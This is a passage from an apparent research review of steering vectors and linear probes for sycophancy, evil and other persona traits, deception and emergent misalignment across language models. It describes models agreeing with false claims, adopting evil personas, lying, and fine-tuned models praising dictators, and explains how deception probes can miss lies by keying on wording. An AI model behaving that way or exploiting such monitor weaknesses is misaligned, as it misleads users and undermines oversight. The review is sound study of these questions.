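The first results were mixed. In Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rated how sycophantic the replies to open-ended questions were, on a scale up to 10. Adding the vector raised the average from 0.58 to 1.26, and subtracting it lowered the average to 0.26. With the vector added at twice that strength, the model told a user who wanted to eat only dessert that this was a great idea. In Llama 2 13B, the measure was the probability of the sycophantic option in multiple-choice questions. It was 0.63 without steering, and it fell both when the vector was subtracted (0.56) and when it was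 added (0.60). Sycophancy changed least of the seven behaviors in that test. The score for corrigibility (accepting correction by developers), for example, ranged from 0.45 to 0.83 with steering.

The method is still a standard baseline, for instance in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026).

### Separating agreement from praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, asked whether agreement and flattery come from the same direction. Let c be the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the correct answer. They define three behaviors:

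- Sycophantic agreement: the model repeats a false claim (y = c, but c ≠ y*).
- Genuine agreement: the model repeats a true claim (y = c = y*).
- Sycophantic praise: the reply flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true.

A model may repeat a user's false claim only because it lacks the right answer. The study therefore kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when the prompt contained no user claim. For each question, the model had to give the right answer in at least 80% of 50 samples and clearly prefer it to the runner-up.

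One of the nine datasets covers simple arithmetic, and the other eight contain factual statements about cities, Spanish words, number comparisons and general knowledge. In a typical prompt, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The prompt introduces the user as a mathematics professor at Caltech so that any praise is plainly excessive. Some control replies are worded like praise but don't flatter the user, such as "You are not exceptional".

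Vennemeyer and colleagues computed difference-in-means vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise at the end of the reply, contrasting examples of each behavior with all other examples. In Qwen 3 30B, the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement have a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, so at that depth the model represents agreement with little distinction between the two kinds. The cosine falls to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rises moderately after layer 30. The praise vector's cosine with each agreement vector stays below 0.2 at every layer.

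The same pattern also appeared in Qwen 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B. Because the pattern is an arrangement of several directions, its recurrence is more informative than five separate successes with a single vector. But all five models processed the same templated text, which could account for part of the agreement.

They tested steering in only three of the five models. The table shows how much each vector changed the rate of its target behavior, and the largest change it caused in either of the other two behaviors. Both figures are averages over all layers, in percentage points.

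| Model | Sycophantic agreement: own / other | Genuine agreement: own / other | Praise: own / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Each vector mainly changes its own behavior in all three models. The praise results are more artificial than the others because, in the praise test, the model completed the words "you are" with an adjective, which a classifier then scored.

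The effects are smaller on harder questions. On 2,451 questions about common misconceptions, Qwen 3 30B agreed with the user's false belief 49.8% of the time. Steering with the sycophantic agreement vector, at eight times the earlier multiplier, raised this rate only to 52.7% or lowered it only to 45.3%, depending on the sign. Genuine agreement changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, but it was already rare, at 6.2%.

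### Agreement plus correctness

The split between the two kinds of agreement may not require any representation of deference. Suppose each activation contains a vector a if the reply agrees with the user and −a if it disagrees. It also contains t if the reply is correct and −t if it is wrong, with t perpendicular to a. Sycophantic agreement then averages a − t. If all four combinations are equally common, the other three average (−a + t)/3. Subtracting gives

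sycophantic agreement vector = (4/3)(a − t)

genuine agreement vector = (4/3)(a + t)

cosine = (‖a‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖t‖²)

The cosine is 0.99 when t is 7% as long as a, and 0.07 when t is 93% as long. A stronger representation of correctness in the model's later layers could therefore be enough to explain the change with depth that Vennemeyer and colleagues observed.

This account also predicts that steering can increase sycophantic agreement while barely changing genuine agreement. Adding a − t pushes the model toward agreeing and toward wrong answers. Both pushes favor repeating the user's claim when it is false, but they work against each other when it is true.

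Vennemeyer and colleagues take the split as support for the view that sycophancy is a learned policy rather than a bias toward echoing the user, but their data don't require that reading. One could test it by comparing two differences, sycophantic minus genuine agreement and wrong minus correct disagreement. If the model represents only agreement and correctness, both differences equal −2t, where t is the correctness direction. If it also represents giving in to the user, the two should differ. Either way, a single direction can't account for both kinds of agreement and for praise.

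Vennemeyer and colleagues explain why a single "sycophancy" vector can still work. If the sycophantic examples mix agreement with praise, their average contains some of each direction, and steering along it shifts both behaviors. Successful steering with such a vector therefore isn't evidence that sycophancy has a single mechanism.

### Facts and opinions

A different division of sycophancy, between giving in on facts and giving in on opinions, does not recur across even two models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared the two kinds in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. In their conversations, the assistant first corrects a false claim or takes a neutral position on an opinion. The user then objects with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong", and the model either gives in or holds its position. They computed one vector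 from each type of conversation in each model.

The cosine between the two vectors was 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. The steering results followed the same pattern. The table shows how many percentage points the rate of giving in changed across the range of steering strengths tested.

| Behavior | Gemma: own vector | Gemma: other vector | Llama: own vector | Llama: other vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
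| Giving in on facts | 68 | 64 | 22 | 11 |
| Giving in on opinions | 80 | 82 | 59 | 19 |

The sycophancy vectors are nearly interchangeable in Gemma but not in Llama. Consistent with this, a probe trained on factual examples had an AUROC of 0.91 on opinions in Gemma but only 0.61 in Llama.

Wording may explain some of this difference. A classifier using only the text of the replies reached an AUROC of 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions for Gemma, compared with 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama. Gemma's sycophantic replies tend to use set phrases such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", and Baez and colleagues read the activations at the end of the reply, so Gemma's shared direction could partly be a direction for apologizing. They acknowledge that the probes may rely on surface features, and they suspect that irrelevant features of the data also weakened factual steering in Llama.

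Pushback conversations are also where residual-stream steering has worked least well. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer after the user disagrees. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), that study could detect the behavior in the residual stream but could steer it only through a few attention heads in the middle layers. As its title states, the later paper found that two small models had no usable direction for giving in.

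### Agreeing with both sides

A vector that makes a model agree less with false claims may also make it agree less with true ones. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this in Llama 3 8B by presenting both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. For example, the user thinks in one conversation that cats are better pets than dogs, and in another that dogs are better. A model that agrees with both is probably following the user. But the model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, and 16% of the time that movies are better, so it seems to have its own preference for books.

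Buchan counted the model as sycophantic on a topic if it agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Seven topics met this threshold, with an average agreement of 93%. Another six topics concerned settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth.

He then subtracted the mean activation before replies that agreed from the mean before replies that disagreed, and added the resulting vector at layer 8. When he added it at twice its length, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell to 9%. Agreement with the true statements also fell, by about a fifth, to 72%. The model affirmed less often that the Earth is round and that vaccines do not cause autism. A test with only the false statements would not have shown this drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

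Buchan concludes that the vector tracks agreement in general but affects some kinds of agreement more than others. Among statements that the model endorsed about equally often without steering, steering reduced agreement by 89% on the sycophantic topics and 14% on the facts. On a subset of items, the gap between the two groups was 75 points with the real vector and 7 points with a random direction.

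Buchan argues that the unequal drops rule out a uniform push toward disagreement. That doesn't seem to follow, because statements with agreement rates near 100% can have very different log-odds. If steering lowered the log-odds of agreeing by 5 for every statement, an agreement rate of 95% would fall to 11%, but one of 99.9% would fall only to 87%. With 20 trials per statement, the two starting rates would be hard to tell apart. Buchan himself suggests that the model's agreement on the sycophantic topics may be shallow.

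He also reports that the activations for sycophantic and factual agreement vary along mostly different directions, although the steering vector overlaps with both sets equally. He takes this as evidence that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently. But one group of prompts is largely about pets, drinks and seasons, and the other is about vaccines and the moon landing. The difference in topics alone could produce this result, and his control, which divided the examples at random, doesn't rule this out.

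The sycophancy depended heavily on the prompt. The original prompt told the model to act as a friend in casual conversation and to give its "genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis". Buchan repeated the test with a neutral prompt and with one that told the model to act as an expert. These repeats used three sycophantic topics, three facts and half the steering strength.

| Prompt | Sycophantic topics: unsteered | Sycophantic topics: steered | True facts: unsteered | True facts: steered |
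|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93% | 41% | 100% | 97% |
| Neutral | 5% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Expert | 2% | 2% | 100% | 93% |

With the neutral prompt there was almost no sycophancy left to reduce, yet the vector still lowered the model's correct agreement by 30 points. The size of the drop is uncertain because it was measured on only about 30 replies, but the vector evidently has an effect even when sycophancy is absent. Since sycophancy was so rare with the neutral prompt, a model told to chat like a friend may just be playing along when it prefers cats in one conversation and dogs in another, which is milder than endorsing a falsehood.

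In Mistral 7B, the topics fell into similar groups, but the same procedure lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%. Buchan therefore couldn't test whether the vector was specific to sycophancy in that model, and the finding that the vector tracks general agreement comes from only one model.

### Role vectors against a targeted vector

Vectors made for another purpose can reduce sycophancy about as well as one built to target it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) reused the role vectors that Lu and colleagues had computed in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. Each vector is the model's average activation when it plays a role, minus its average when it answers as its usual assistant. Kelkar and colleagues compared the vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) with a CAA vector built from about 2,000 labeled sycophancy questions.

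They tested the vectors on 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two options. They presented each question with its options in both orders because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time. Their main measure is the log-odds of the option that matches the user's view. In the table, the log-odds column shows how much steering changed this measure, and the rate column shows how much it changed how often the model preferred that option, in percentage points.

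| Vector | Gemma: log-odds | Gemma: rate | Qwen: log-odds | Qwen: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |
| Random, at CAA's strength | −0.22 | −0.5 | −1.10 | −5.3 |

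In log-odds, the three roles average 68% of CAA's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. In rates, the figures are about 103% in Gemma and 62% in Qwen. "About equally well" is a fair description, but the exact percentages depend on the measure.

The random controls are convincing only in Gemma, where the effect of every critical role lies at least 2.5 standard deviations beyond the average of ten random vectors. In Qwen, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, by amounts that varied widely. The effects of the roles there lie only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, and that of the CAA vector about 1.0. Much of the effect in Qwen, including the CAA vector's, may come from disturbing the model at all, whatever the direction.

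The role vectors all have cosines with the CAA vector of at most 0.17 in absolute value. The CAA vector points toward sycophancy and the critical roles reduce it, yet in Gemma their cosines are zero or slightly positive. The Skeptic vector therefore can't work in Gemma by canceling the CAA component. In Qwen the cosines are negative, so canceling could contribute a little.

The names of the roles do not reliably predict their effects. Conformist roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy. Scientist and Contrarian reduced it in both models, but this required steering Gemma toward these roles and Qwen away from them. Kelkar and colleagues left these two roles out of their main comparison and tuned the strength and sign of every vector on other sycophancy questions.

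They also checked Qwen on 16 true and false factual claims. It stated the correct fact every time when steered with Skeptic, Judge or CAA. This is compatible with Buchan's result because the two tests measured different things. They graded only whether the reply contained the correct fact, while Buchan measured whether the model agreed with the claim.

### What counts as the sycophancy direction

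If nearly perpendicular vectors reduce sycophancy by similar amounts, the success of one doesn't show that it is the model's sycophancy direction. The log-odds of one option over another is a single number, and many different changes to the activations can lower it. This is one reason that finding such a vector in several separately trained models is, on its own, weak evidence that they share a kind of direction.

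The low cosines don't prove that the vectors work through separate mechanisms. Later layers can combine perpendicular directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues showed for refusal, so the role vectors and the CAA vector might both weaken the model's tendency to agree.

Ablation could help here, but the evidence on sycophancy comes mostly from steering. Vennemeyer and colleagues removed each behavior's directions from the activations of all five models. A linear score could then no longer detect that behavior, but it could generally still detect the other two in later layers. They did not report whether removing the directions stops a model from being sycophantic. Arditi and colleagues used that kind of test to show that refusal depends on the direction they found.

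Some researchers hope to trace the different forms of sycophancy to a common basis in personality traits. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) computed a sycophancy vector and six trait vectors in small Llama and Qwen models, and found that sycophancy aligned most with extraversion. They had not yet tried steering with combinations of traits. Others treat sycophancy as a persona trait in its own right and extract its vector from replies written under contrasting instructions.

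"Sycophancy direction" is therefore a shared label for different contrasts. There is good evidence that praise is separate from agreement in several models, and that agreement with false claims is separable from agreement with true ones. Giving in on facts and giving in on opinions seem to share a direction in some models but not in others. There is some evidence of transfer between closely related models. Panickssery and colleagues copied vectors for the behaviors they studied from the Llama 2 7B base model into the chat version fine-tuned from it, where the vectors still had a significant effect. None of these studies copied a sycophancy vector between separately trained models.

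## Evil and other persona traits across models and during pretraining

Researchers can treat sycophancy as a character trait, like cruelty or humor, and extract a vector for each trait by having the model act it out. This method has produced working vectors in Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Apertus models. In OLMo 3 7B, the vector for evil already works after 0.22% of pretraining, which suggests that separate models could form the same kind of direction because they learn from similar text. None of the studies below tested whether an evil vector from one model works in a separately trained one. One of them transferred a deception probe between model families, but the probe may partly detect how its prompts were written.

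### How to extract a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Two later papers that use it are Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. The steps are:

1. Define the trait. Evil, for example, means actively seeking to harm or manipulate people.
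2. Write five pairs of system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait, and the other tells it to do the opposite.
3. Write 20 questions that give the trait a chance to appear, such as what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet.
4. Have the model answer every question under all ten prompts, which gives 200 replies.
5. Have a second model score each reply from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence, and discard replies that don't follow their instruction or don't make sense.
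6. Average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the replies, separately for the two kinds of prompt, and subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the trait.

The filter matters because a chat model often declines to play a villain, and its refusals would otherwise enter the average for evil.

A persona vector is also a difference-in-means vector, but Arditi and colleagues computed theirs at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Persona vectors average over the reply, so they may capture both the content of evil text and whatever leads the model to write it. To test whether the vector affects behavior, researchers use it to steer the model on new questions, without asking it to be evil, and have the judge score the replies.

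### The first 0.22% of pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. They used 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, saved between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion training tokens, and 15 of Apertus 8B, a multilingual model with a different data mix and training recipe. Because a model in the middle of pretraining doesn't follow system prompts, they described a character called Alex, who was either malicious or kind, and had the model continue sentences about what Alex would do.

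The first usable vectors in OLMo appeared about 13 billion tokens into pretraining. Before that, the model's text was incoherent or didn't show the traits, so the directions may exist earlier in a form this method can't detect. The evil vector had close to its full effect almost immediately. By 21 billion tokens, the sycophantic and impolite vectors also worked fairly well for steering, but the humorous vector was still weak at the end of pretraining. Apertus had working vectors at its first available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, which is too late to show when they formed.

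The effects are modest. In the final OLMo base model, adding the evil vector at half the activation's length raised the average evil score from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, nor did vectors computed from the same replies with shuffled labels. The shuffled control is more informative because it shows that the effect depends on the contrast between evil and kind replies rather than on something common to all of them.

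It is less clear what the earliest vectors represent. After OLMo had been trained on only 21 billion tokens, the steered model continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors by having him kill them. A vector that only made the text more violent could produce the same continuation and the same high score.

### From early vectors to the finished model

The persona vectors change a lot during pretraining, mostly early on. The earliest vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. The evil and impolite vectors change in similar ways, while the sycophantic vector stays closest to its starting direction.

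Vectors from early checkpoints steered the finished OLMo chat model, and later checkpoints gave stronger vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that training a model as an assistant adjusts traits that pretraining has already formed. Preference optimization weakened OLMo's evil and sycophantic vectors more than any other stage did.

The partial overlap between early and late vectors could explain this transfer. With a cosine of 0.3, a push along the early vector moves the activation along the final one by 30% of the push's length. The push used to steer the chat model toward evil was 55% as long as the activation, so even the earliest vector would have moved the activation by about 17% of its length along the final direction. That may be enough to have an effect even if the rest of the early vector does nothing.

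The evil vector also persisted less well in Apertus. Evil vectors extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version, although the early sycophantic and impolite vectors mostly still worked. The researchers used a weaker push for evil (30% of the activation's length, compared with 50% and 70% for the other two), which might explain some of the difference. The claim that an evil direction forms early and survives to the finished model has good support in only one of the two models.

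### Several kinds of evil

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the psychologist Roy Baumeister's classification to identify the kinds of evil the models expressed. It distinguishes harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a wounded ego, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. Among the replies used for extraction, wounded ego and idealism were rare at every checkpoint, and sadism became more common early in pretraining. Apertus had a similar profile, but both models received the same extraction prompts, which may have favored some kinds of evil over others.

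The researchers also tried two other ways of eliciting evil from a base model, short dialogues and stories. The table shows how many points each vector added to the final OLMo base model's evil score in each test format.

| Vector extracted from | Descriptions | Dialogues | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of Alex | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

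All three vectors work in all three formats, though the dialogue vector's effect on stories is not statistically significant. Yet the cosines between the three vectors are below 0.5. Replacing the judge with a different model barely changes the vectors, with cosines of at least 0.93.

Evil vectors with low cosines can still share a common direction. Three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.45 each have a cosine of about 0.80 with their average, so each could consist of a large shared part plus a part specific to its format. But the format-specific parts seem to affect the kind of evil that results. The dialogue vectors for OLMo and Apertus were extracted in the same way and both worked, but steering produced more idealism and very little sadism in OLMo, and more sadism and wounded ego in Apertus.

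### Why separate models might form the same kind of direction

Training text includes many speakers who are consistently cruel, flattering or rude. A model can better predict what a speaker will say next if it tracks what sort of person is speaking. Two models trained separately on similar text have the same prediction task, which is a reason to expect each to form directions for such traits. This fits the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues (2026), in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training selects one of them.

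Moskvoretskii and colleagues' findings fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't vary the training data. One test would be to train a model on text without villains and see whether the evil vector still forms.

The explanation also does little to show whether a vector from one model would work in another. Similar training text could explain why two models represent the same traits, but not why they would use the same coordinates. A map fitted on neutral text would convert one model's evil vector into the other's only if that vector had the same relation to other directions in both models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues transferred vectors only between stages of a single training run, which share a basis, and never from OLMo to Apertus.

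### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues compare the order of roles in each model, which doesn't require a map between the models. Agreement between Gemma, Qwen and Llama falls from the first component of the role vectors to the third.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma with either |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | near 0 |

The first component separates fantastical characters from assistant-like roles in all three models. In Qwen and Llama, the second runs from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, but in Gemma it runs from informal to systematic roles.

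Some of the agreement probably comes from the text, since a ghost's answers will differ from a consultant's in any model. Applying the same analysis to a text encoder, a network that represents the content of passages as vectors, would show how much agreement remains after accounting for content.

For steering, Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus the average over all roles. In the middle layer of each model, this axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. Steering away from the assistant end made all three models more willing to take on another identity. Qwen tended to claim a human past, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters, and Llama did both about equally often. The order of roles along the axis is therefore more similar across the models than the effect of steering away from the assistant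 end.

The axis measures how far a role is from the assistant, not how evil it is. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful replies. Across roles in Qwen, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52).

Like the trait vectors, the axis seems to originate partly in pretraining. Lu and colleagues extracted it from chat models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When given "My job is to" to complete, the base models steered toward the assistant end described themselves more often as therapists and consultants and less often as people with a spiritual purpose. The effects on personality differed between the two models. Gemma described itself as less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama described itself as less open-minded.

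### Three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues looked for the components that write persona vectors into the residual stream. They extracted vectors for six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humor, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. An attention layer adds up the outputs of many heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens separately. The vectors' direction in the residual stream changes sharply at one attention layer (usually layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) and hardly changes after it.

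To find the heads responsible, they computed a persona vector from each head's own output and scored it by

s = (head's contribution to the persona vector) · (persona vector of the whole attention layer)

In each model, three heads in that layer scored far above the rest, and they were the same three for every trait. Steering any of them raised the trait scores. In most comparisons, steering these heads changed the trait more than steering the residual stream, for the same loss of coherence.

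They then instructed Qwen to show each trait while they zeroed the outputs of high-scoring heads, first in layer 20 and then in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores dropped sharply, while zeroing random heads had no such effect. Coherence and accuracy on a knowledge test held steady. Because the test included heads in layers 15 and 19 as well as layer 20, it doesn't show that a persona depends on only three heads.

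The pattern holds only partly in two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 30B. Both have such heads, but in several layers, and Gemma's persona vectors change direction sharply more than once. Izawa and colleagues suggest that size or architecture could explain this, but they can't separate the two because the larger models differ from the smaller ones in both.

The same heads are involved in both evil and humor, so they probably don't distinguish one trait from another. They may just carry the description of the character from the system prompt to the reply. Izawa and colleagues computed every vector by contrasting system prompts, so heads that carry this description would score highly for all traits. Repeating the analysis on a model that shows a trait without being told to would test this explanation.

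A small experiment on Qwen 3 32B supports the idea that attention carries the persona forward. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) used a conversation in which the model had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They shifted the data stored from the model's earlier replies, which attention reads when the model generates new text, by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials without the shift and a language model in all ten trials with it.

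### Deception directions in several families

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) computed a separate deception direction for each of four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They averaged the model's activations for 12 deceptive roles and subtracted the average for 13 honest ones. They used each direction as a probe on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies written by the same four models. In three of the models, the direction at the middle layer transferred across kinds of lie better than probes trained on a single dataset. It failed in Qwen, even with a set of roles that Qwen played more reliably.

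In the hardest part of the benchmark, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it does know. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies take this form, and checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that had exactly the same wording, "I do not know the answer." On these, none of the persona-based directions in Llama did better than the range of 1,000 random directions. The three main versions also failed this test in Qwen and were borderline in Gemma, while one of them passed in Mistral. The directions appear to detect mostly how a denial is worded.

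The researchers also built a direction by contrasting questions that the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest replies in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. Neither of the two methods works in all four models, so it is unclear whether a deception direction even recurs across models.

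Other probes seem to detect the instruction to deceive. Researchers often train them by pairing a statement with an instruction to pretend to be honest or deceptive, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) does in Gemma 2 9B. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained new probes in models of several sizes. In 29% to 41% of the examples labeled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to deceive, so it may not have deceived. The probes scored these examples the same as successful lies.

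Even within one model, probes may not detect every kind of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), whose main experiments use Llama 3.3 70B, found that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four. But they did poorly on sycophantic lies and on a dataset that separates what is true from what the user expects to hear.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) transfers probes between model families. It describes each activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples, so the models do not need to share coordinates. Probes trained in one family detected instructed lies in two others with an average AUROC of 0.933. But in the main probe experiments, the lies all follow the same role-play template, while the honest answers follow short, direct questions, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the template. Better evidence of a shared representation is the lower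 average of 0.821, from tests that changed both the model family and the way of eliciting lies.

Nyoma could not steer with the deception direction. Adding it to honest runs produced incoherent text in all eight attempts, and subtracting it from deceptive runs never made them truthful. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness directions are stronger evidence of transfer between model families, because the transferred vectors also had a steering effect.

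### Directions that depend on the current persona

Beckmann and Butlin argue that the persona a model adopts may affect some of its judgments about what is good or true, not only what it says. They rely on two studies, one about preferences and one about truth.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks. They used the choices to score how strongly each model preferred each task, then trained a separate probe for each model to predict these scores from its activations. On new tasks, the probes' predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

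They then gave Gemma an evil persona. As the ordinary assistant, it had an average probe score 4.5 points lower on harmful tasks than on benign ones. Under the evil persona, the score was 1.2 points higher on harmful tasks. A probe trained on a text encoder's vectors for the same conversations also shifted by 2.2 points toward the harmful tasks, but it still scored the benign ones higher. The text can therefore explain some of the change, but probably not all of it.

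The assistant's probe also predicted the evil persona's choices, but only weakly (correlation 0.24). The two personas' preferences correlate at −0.15, so a probe that tracked only what the assistant likes should have done worse. Steering gives stronger evidence. In Gemma, adding the assistant's preference vector to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the chance of choosing the first from about 5% to 95%, averaged over six personas. On open-ended questions, the same vector made the evil persona more evil but did not measurably change how evil the assistant was.

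*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) used a direction that separates true from false answers in Gemma. The researchers replayed conversations to the model, including one in which an AI comes to describe itself as a god. The direction came to score false answers above true ones on questions related to the conversation, but its scores on general questions stayed roughly the same.

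That last result limits the argument, because if the model's whole view of truth depended on its persona, its answers to general questions should also have changed. Gemma also hadn't written those conversations, so it may have been representing what someone else in the text believed. Beckmann and Butlin themselves cite Sturgeon and colleagues (2026), who found that playing a historical figure leaves a model's representations of truth largely intact. The evidence for preferences is stronger because the researchers also changed the model's choices in those experiments.

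The persona a model adopts matters when comparing directions across models. Suppose a researcher computes the difference in activations between harmful and benign tasks, with one model acting as the assistant and another as an evil persona. Even if both models have the same kind of preference direction, the two difference vectors could point in opposite directions along it.

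## Misalignment directions in models fine-tuned on different harmful data

Fine-tuning can make a model behave badly even when nobody asks it to. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may later praise dictators or recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and some have argued that models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful data converge on one misalignment direction.

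The evidence supports a shared misalignment direction among models fine-tuned on different datasets of harmful advice, but not when the data is code. Most of it comes from comparing fine-tunes of a single checkpoint, so it is weak evidence about separately pretrained models. One study transferred directions found with insecure-code data between base models, but random vectors had much of the same effect.

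### From insecure code to broad misbehavior

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that these models gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a wider set of 48. The broad misbehavior largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the data matters as well as its content.

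Turner and colleagues later produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. In one of their financial examples, a parent asks about a savings account for a child's education, and the assistant recommends cryptocurrencies. Studies usually have a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

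The claim that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets share a misalignment direction comes from Soligo and colleagues (2025). *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes this direction as the difference between a fine-tuned model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Soligo and colleagues found that the directions from different models were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. They could also use the direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another.

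### Agreement between fine-tunes of one checkpoint

Similar misalignment directions in fine-tunes of one checkpoint are weaker evidence of a general pattern than similar directions in separately pretrained models. The checkpoint may already have a direction for reckless or malicious characters, which each harmful dataset might strengthen. The fine-tunes would then have similar directions even if another developer's model represented such characters differently.

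The same problem affects evidence about how the model produces the behavior. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B separately on the three advice datasets. They ranked the attention heads by how far each head's fine-tuned output moved the original model toward the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes.

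Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial model and from 42% to 11% in the sports model. Replacing the output of random heads in the same layers had little effect.

The heads clearly matter, but some of the overlap may come from the method. Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model. Izawa and colleagues found that the same few heads carried every persona trait they tried, including humor. The heads shared by the three models fine-tuned on harmful data may therefore not be specific to misalignment.

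High-variance coordinates can also inflate the cosines. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 in their first entry and 1 in their second. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Whitening, which here means dividing each entry by its standard deviation, turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compares misalignment directions from Qwen 2.5 32B models fine-tuned on four harmful datasets. Whitening reduced the cosine similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest whitened cosine was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Insecure-code directions from training runs with different random seeds were much more similar, with whitened cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.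 Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the four datasets produce largely different directions within a partly shared subspace.

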